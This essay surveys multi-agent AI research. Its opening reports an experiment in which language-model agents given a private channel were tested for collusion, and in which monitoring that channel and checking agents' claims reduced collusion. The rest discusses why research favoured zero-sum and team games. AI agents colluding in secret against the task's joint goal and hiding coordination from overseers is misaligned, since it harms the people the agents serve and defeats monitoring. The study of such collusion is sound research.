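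In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without telling them to collude. They tested 19 models this way and compared the results with runs that had no private channel.

| Average change with a private channel | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating of the messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition's advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

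The private channel clearly changed how the agents' messages were rated, but the experiment doesn't show that it changed their actions. The coalition's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, though we would expect a rise for about half of them by chance. The paper's abstract nonetheless states that most models tend to collude.

The messages themselves may also have been innocent. On one of the rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In an example from the private channel, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

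There is some evidence that the channel affected one model's actions. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times with and without the channel, and the coalition's advantage was 2.18 higher on average with it (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for the large effect it had shown in the first experiment.

Giving the two agents an explicit second goal, to maximise their own combined reward, had a more visible effect. The coalition's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion rating rose by at least one point in 15. But instructions alone didn't make the agents good at colluding. Some planned to collude in their messages and then chose ordinary actions. In the hospital task, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies.

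Nakamura and colleagues found that monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims before others rely on them each significantly reduced collusion. They also recommend closer supervision of agents that control resources the others need.

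## Why has research concentrated on the cases with easy goals?

Nakamura and colleagues could give a precise definition of collusion because each of their tasks had one joint score for all the agents to maximise. Researchers who study teams with a shared score, or two players with opposed interests, don't first have to settle what counts as doing well. In a 2021 *Nature* commentary, excerpted by The Living Library, Allan Dafoe and five co-authors wrote that most headline results with several AI agents came from two-player zero-sum games such as backgammon, chess, Go and poker, but we can't tell from headline results what most researchers work on.

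### How strong is the tilt?

Dafoe and colleagues looked for more systematic evidence in 2020. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into work on conflicting interests, common interests and mixed motives. They then checked how often papers from different fields cited each group.

| Field of the citing papers | Share of multi-agent citations that go to work on pure conflict |
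|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | about 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

By these figures, a machine-learning paper that cites 20 multi-agent papers would cite two or three about pure conflict. An economics paper that also cites 20 would usually include one or none.

The difference is large, but pure conflict doesn't dominate any of these fields, since roughly 85 per cent or more of the citations are to other work. Dafoe and colleagues also describe their keywords as only a rough proxy. A citation may be only a passing mention. For example, a paper on traffic lights might cite AlphaGo in its first paragraph to show what reinforcement learning can do. Famous results can therefore raise the machine-learning figure even if few researchers work on such games.

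Research has also favoured small numbers of players. In 2006, Shoham and colleagues noted that most learning results concerned two agents, and asked whether this was for technical convenience or because larger groups were less relevant. In 2023, Du and colleagues found that most research on competitive settings still dealt with two agents.

The citation figures don't cover the other easy case, in which all agents share one payoff. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative learning from 2016 to 2022. The most popular test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit of a team that fights the computer. The only other test close to it in popularity was the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), a set of simple tasks for agents that move around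 a plane. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that the same two tests were the most popular. These counts show that research on cooperative learning is concentrated on a narrow set of tests, but because both reviews collected only cooperative papers, they don't show how much of the whole field this research makes up.

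More recent reviews suggest that this focus has lasted. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) still lists MPE and SMAC among the widely used environments. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) covers only "either competitive or cooperative" games and has no separate category for mixed motives. Pant and Yu also write that benchmarks have historically favoured these two settings. They were introducing their own mixed-motive benchmark, and Dafoe and colleagues were arguing for a new field of research on cooperation, so both groups had a reason to stress the gap.

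### How rare are the easy games?

A count of the simplest games suggests that most situations are not zero-sum, and that the research focus on zero-sum games needs another explanation. In these games, two players have two actions each, which makes four possible outcomes, and each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst without ties. Each player can rank them in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the two rows or the two columns of the payoff table doesn't change the game, so this total counts every game four times. As *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) explains, this leaves 144 different games.

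In a game of pure conflict, one player's ranking of the outcomes is the reverse of the other's. Each of the row player's 24 rankings has only one reverse, so 24 of the 576 combinations are pure conflict, or 6 of the 144 games. By the same reasoning, the two players have identical rankings in another 6. The remaining 132 games, about 92 per cent, have mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues use the same set of games to argue that players nearly always have some interest in common.

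Exact opposition is even less likely in larger games. When two players have three actions each, there are nine possible outcomes, and if each player ranks them at random, the chance that one ranking reverses the other is 1 in 362,880. Adding a third player usually lets two of the players gain by cooperating, as the lemonade sellers did when they stood opposite each other.

Two players can rank the outcomes of a game in opposite orders without the game being zero-sum. Suppose deal A gives the row player 10 and the column player 1, while deal B gives them 0 and 2. The row player prefers A and the column player prefers B. But if the row player can pay the column player 5 to accept A, they end up with 5 and 6, which both prefer to B.

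In their work on alliances, Hughes and colleagues tested payoffs instead of rankings. They generated 1,000 two-player, two-action games with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1, and compared the players' combined payoff in the four outcomes. All four totals are equal in a zero-sum game, or in one that differs from it only by a constant. Very few of the random games came close to this. The chance that all four totals lie within 0.1 of each other is about 0.16 per cent.

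Both exercises treat every game as equally likely, but payoffs in real situations aren't drawn at random. People organise contests on purpose, and a company may own every robot in its warehouse. The counts show that exactly opposed interests would be rare if they arose by chance. Dafoe and colleagues believe that such situations are also relatively rare in the real world, but they don't measure this.

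### Proofs and scores

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that zero-sum games may have received so much attention because they are mathematically tractable, in that a linear programme solves them and solutions from different designers are compatible. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) supports this, describing a focus on zero-sum, common-payoff or symmetric games as one way that researchers reduce complexity. Early work on learning suggests another advantage of such games, which is that convergence is easier to prove. When researchers extended Q-learning to games with other mixtures of interests, two of the best-known methods, Nash-Q and Friend-or-Foe Q, came with proofs of convergence, but according to Shoham and colleagues these proofs covered only slightly more than the zero-sum and common-payoff games.

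But economists know the same theorems, and their papers cite work on pure conflict least of all, so tractability alone can't explain why machine learning differs from economics. One likely reason is that economists mostly want to understand trade, which usually benefits both sides, while machine-learning researchers want a task where they can show improvement.

A score that nobody disputes is very useful in research. In 1950 Claude Shannon, one of the first people to describe how a computer could play chess, thought the game a good place to start partly because the permitted moves and the final goal, checkmate, are both sharply defined. Quanta Magazine (2018) makes the same point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and a Japanese form of chess. The program's objective was to maximise a score of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win.

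Hughes and colleagues list two practical advantages of such games for research. Researchers can measure progress by playing human experts, and they can rank games by difficulty according to how many positions each one has. They write that games with mixed interests have no canonical measure of performance, which makes algorithms hard to compare. In the three-plan game, for example, one algorithm might lead the agents to payoffs of 7 and 4, and another to 5 and 5. To decide which algorithm is better, a reviewer must first choose a welfare function.

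The need for a score also explains why researchers study teams. Gorsane and colleagues note that when agents share their rewards, methods for evaluating a single learner often work unchanged, because there is only one total to track.

The need for a score seems to be the best-supported explanation, because it applies to both of the easy cases and because a pioneer of the field gave it as his own reason. An undisputed score can still be misleading, as KataGo's wins were.

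Some researchers also choose team problems because their intended applications have a single owner. Singh and colleagues mention resource allocation, network routing and traffic signals, which they say suit a shared reward. A city that runs all its traffic lights can reasonably train them to reduce total waiting time, though it still has to decide whether drivers on a quiet side street may wait five minutes to keep the main road moving.

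### Free opponents and famous games

Self-play lets researchers generate as much training data as their computing power allows. *SPIRAL* (2025), which applies self-play to language models, explains that the method is attractive because the result of each game provides automatic feedback and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

Yet self-play produces just as much data in Hanabi or Diplomacy, where it led to programs that did badly with players they hadn't trained with. Plentiful data help most in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy doesn't have this problem. So the explanation based on plentiful data depends on the mathematics of these games and isn't a separate cause.

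Public contests have probably mattered too. The table lists some of the best-known programs that beat strong human players or came close to the best.

| Year | Program | Game | Sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | TD-Gammon | Backgammon | 2 players |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Chess | 2 players |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | 2 players |
| 2017 | Libratus | Two-player poker | 2 players |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 2 players |
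| 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 2 teams of 5 |
| 2019 | Pluribus | Six-player poker | 6 players |
| 2022 | Cicero | Diplomacy with messages | 7 players |

Six of the eight games have two sides. When Pluribus appeared, Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, said that the multiplayer aspect was "not present at all" in other games then under study, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *No limit*. He was exaggerating, since the lemonade contests, little known outside the field, had taken place a decade earlier.

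Chess became a grand challenge for a generation of AI researchers, according to DeepMind's team, quoted in Scientific American. In the same article, the IBM computer scientist Murray Campbell calls board games a logical starting point because both players can see all the information. His reason is unrelated to the players' opposed interests. Researchers may have picked chess and Go because the games were hard, familiar and fully visible, and the easy goal may have been incidental.

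Companies also wanted publicity. After a program from OpenAI won at Dota 2, The Conversation reported that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM were investing millions of dollars in programs that could play digital games at a superhuman level. A victory over a champion is easy to understand and would draw more attention than a program that found a fair compromise between two strangers. It is hard to tell how much publicity influenced researchers' choice of topic, because Dafoe and colleagues counted citations and didn't ask anybody about their motives.

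### Why old benchmarks stay in use

Once many researchers use a benchmark, newcomers have good reason to use it too, because readers will want to compare a new algorithm with the old ones. SMAC made this particularly convenient because it offered 23 battle maps of varying difficulty, and its creators also released software for running the existing algorithms.

Researchers kept using the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) after it had become too easy. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best algorithms won nearly all their battles on most of the 14 popular maps. *SMACv2* (2022) then showed that the original battles had too little randomness, and Singh and colleagues explain that an agent could solve them by memorising what to do at each time step. The new version varies the unit types and starting positions, and algorithms that did well on the original struggled to win.

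Researchers who agreed on a score could still reach different conclusions about the same algorithms, depending on which maps they chose. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original data for two algorithms, QMIX and VDN. With all 14 maps included, QMIX was clearly better. When they kept only six maps, a typical number for a paper, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster.

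Benchmarks help explain why research has stayed concentrated on cases with easy goals, but they can't explain how that began, because somebody first had to decide that these tasks were worth building. Benchmarks may also draw research toward cases with harder goals. Melting Pot gave researchers a ready-made set of mixed-motive tests, and later contests built on it.

### Decades of work on bargaining and auctions

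The concentration on easy goals is mainly in research on learning. In their history of the wider field, Dafoe and colleagues describe researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s building multi-agent systems for markets, auctions, resource management and automated negotiation. Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that the field should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest. She organised existing work by how far the agents' interests agreed, how many agents there were, whether they were people or machines, whether they could build institutions, and how many resources they needed to communicate and compute.

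Kraus complained about easy goals in research on teams before the famous results in Go and poker. The complaint didn't change research on learning very much. When Liviu Panait and Sean Luke reviewed cooperative multi-agent learning in 2005, they still covered mostly settings where all agents want the same thing.

Research on auctions and negotiation often had a measurable goal. Shoham and colleagues mention the Trading Agent Competition, in which programs from different teams trade with each other. A trading program can aim for the highest profit, and an auction designer can aim for revenue. These goals are precise because each serves one party, but they don't specify how well everyone else should do. A program's profit also depends on which other programs compete.

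Given this older work, it is unlikely that researchers avoided mixed motives because they didn't know about them. A more likely explanation is that machine learning had different needs. Dafoe and colleagues add that some parts of the older field progressed slowly because the problems were complex, and that advances in learning now make those problems worth another attempt.

### Do methods from the easy cases carry over?

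Researchers can defend focusing on easy goals because people usually solve simple cases first, and because several methods from zero-sum games have proved useful elsewhere. Du and colleagues mention one use that involves no real opponent. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a road will be can train a car against an imaginary opponent that chooses the worst conditions within some range. The resulting policy should cope with milder conditions too.

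Dafoe and colleagues give the example of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that researchers developed for poker and later used to improve play in a mixed-motive setting. They cite a 2019 paper by Jack Serrino and co-authors that applies the method to Avalon, a game in which players belong to one of two teams but some don't know who their teammates are. This is a real extension, because the program has to work out whom to trust. But each team still wins or loses as a whole, so the designers didn't have to decide how to divide the gains from cooperation.

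A more direct way to reuse both easy cases is to split a game into a part where the players' interests are identical and a part where they are opposed. Each player's shared part is half of the combined payoff, and the opposed part is the rest of that player's payoff. The three-plan game splits like this when the agents match, and both parts are 0 when they don't.

| Plan | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
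|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 2 | 6, 6 | 4, −4 |
| Y | 7, 4 | 5.5, 5.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Z | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

In the shared part, the best outcome is X, which is worth 6 to each agent. The opposed part has a minimax value of 0, because the column agent can hold the row agent to 0 by choosing Z. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed adding the two results, which gives each agent 6. The agents can get this by both choosing X, after which the row agent pays the column agent 4. Hughes and colleagues mention a learning method based on this idea, Coco-Q, which achieved the highest total payoff in a range of small grid games.

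This solution uses only tools from the easy cases, but it also requires payments in a common unit and a binding contract, which those cases don't provide. The contract prevents the row agent from keeping the 4 after they have met on X. Without payments and a contract, the two parts conflict, because the column agent should choose X in the first and Z in the second.

Critics of this focus therefore stress trust and commitment. Dafoe and colleagues point out that some problems of trust and commitment arise only when motives are mixed. In a two-player zero-sum game, any promise that helps the speaker must harm the listener, so the listener has no reason to rely on it. Two teammates with the same payoff have no reason to break a promise. A program trained only on these two kinds of game never has to learn when a partner with different interests will keep its word.

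### What happens when players assume the worst

Another way to test whether methods carry over is to use minimax play in games that aren't zero-sum. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) compares the results at Nash equilibria with the results when both players secure their highest guaranteed payoff. In the three-plan game, this caution clearly harms both agents, since they would do better by matching on any plan.

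But in other games, both players do better by playing safe than they would at any equilibrium. The paper proves that this can't happen when each player has only two actions, but can once one of them has a third. An example is the prisoner's dilemma with an added act of sabotage, which always leaves the saboteur with −1 and hurts a defector badly.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
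| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, −1 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −5, −1 |
| Sabotage | −1, 0 | −1, −5 | −1, −1 |

Nobody has a reason to choose sabotage, because cooperating always gives a higher payoff. The only equilibrium is therefore still mutual defection, which gives each player 1. But a player who assumes the worst has to consider that the other player might choose sabotage. She could lose 5 by defecting, while cooperating guarantees her at least 0, so she cooperates. If both players reason like this, each gets 3.

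The ranking holds under small changes to the payoffs, so such games are more than a mathematical curiosity. But they don't make minimax play a good general goal. Two minimax players cooperate here only because defection has the worse worst case, and in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma both would defect. A designer therefore has to know the payoffs before she can tell whether minimax will help.

### Easy cases within mixed-motive research

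Even researchers who study mixed motives have often picked games with a fairly obvious goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that the social dilemmas in most learning research have a single compelling cooperative outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, almost everybody would call mutual cooperation the right result, and the hard part is getting the agents to choose it. In the three-plan game, by contrast, three outcomes could reasonably be called the cooperative one.

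Experiments with LOLA showed that agents that succeed in social dilemmas may fail in games with several goals to choose from. So a growing number of papers on social dilemmas doesn't necessarily mean progress on choosing among goals.

### Language models return to zero-sum games

Researchers now also use self-play on contests to train language models to reason. *SPIRAL* trains a model against copies of itself in two-player zero-sum games played in words. It reports that the resulting reasoning skills transfer broadly and appear in models of several designs. People don't have to write the training problems or grade the answers, because the rules determine who won.

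Here the developers train a model to win only so that it will reason better, and they can check its reasoning with separate tests. The objection that zero-sum games never teach trust is therefore weaker than it would be for a program meant to negotiate. But tests of reasoning don't show whether such training also changes how a model treats a partner it could cooperate with.

Turning negotiations into contests to fit this kind of training would be risky. Suppose the designers of the three-plan game declared the higher earner the winner and scored each agent by its lead over the other. The row agent would score 8 on X, 3 on Y, and 0 on either Z or a mismatch. The column agent's scores would be the negatives of these, so it would prefer a mismatch to X or Y and be indifferent between a mismatch and Z. It would have no reason to reach an agreement, although every match gives both principals more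 than a mismatch does.

Public arenas for language models have also started with games that have a clear winner. Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament between language models, and later added poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, players talk to each other to find the hidden members of the opposing side, and must judge whom to believe. But the game still has two sides with opposed interests, and it is clear which side won.

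Research on mixed motives has continued to grow. Dafoe and colleagues saw signs of this in 2020, in work on alliances and taxes, but thought reinforcement learning was turning mainly towards games of pure common interest such as Hanabi and Overcooked. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published results from the Concordia contest, tests of vision-language models in VS-BENCH, and Pant and Yu's 20 mixed-motive environments. These examples don't show that mixed-motive work makes up a larger share of research than before, because the number of papers on contests and teams may have grown just as fast.

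Scores in some of the new tests, including Concordia and VS-BENCH, also depend on what their designers decided in advance to count as cooperative, which is the hard question. Pant and Yu leave the choice of reward to the user.
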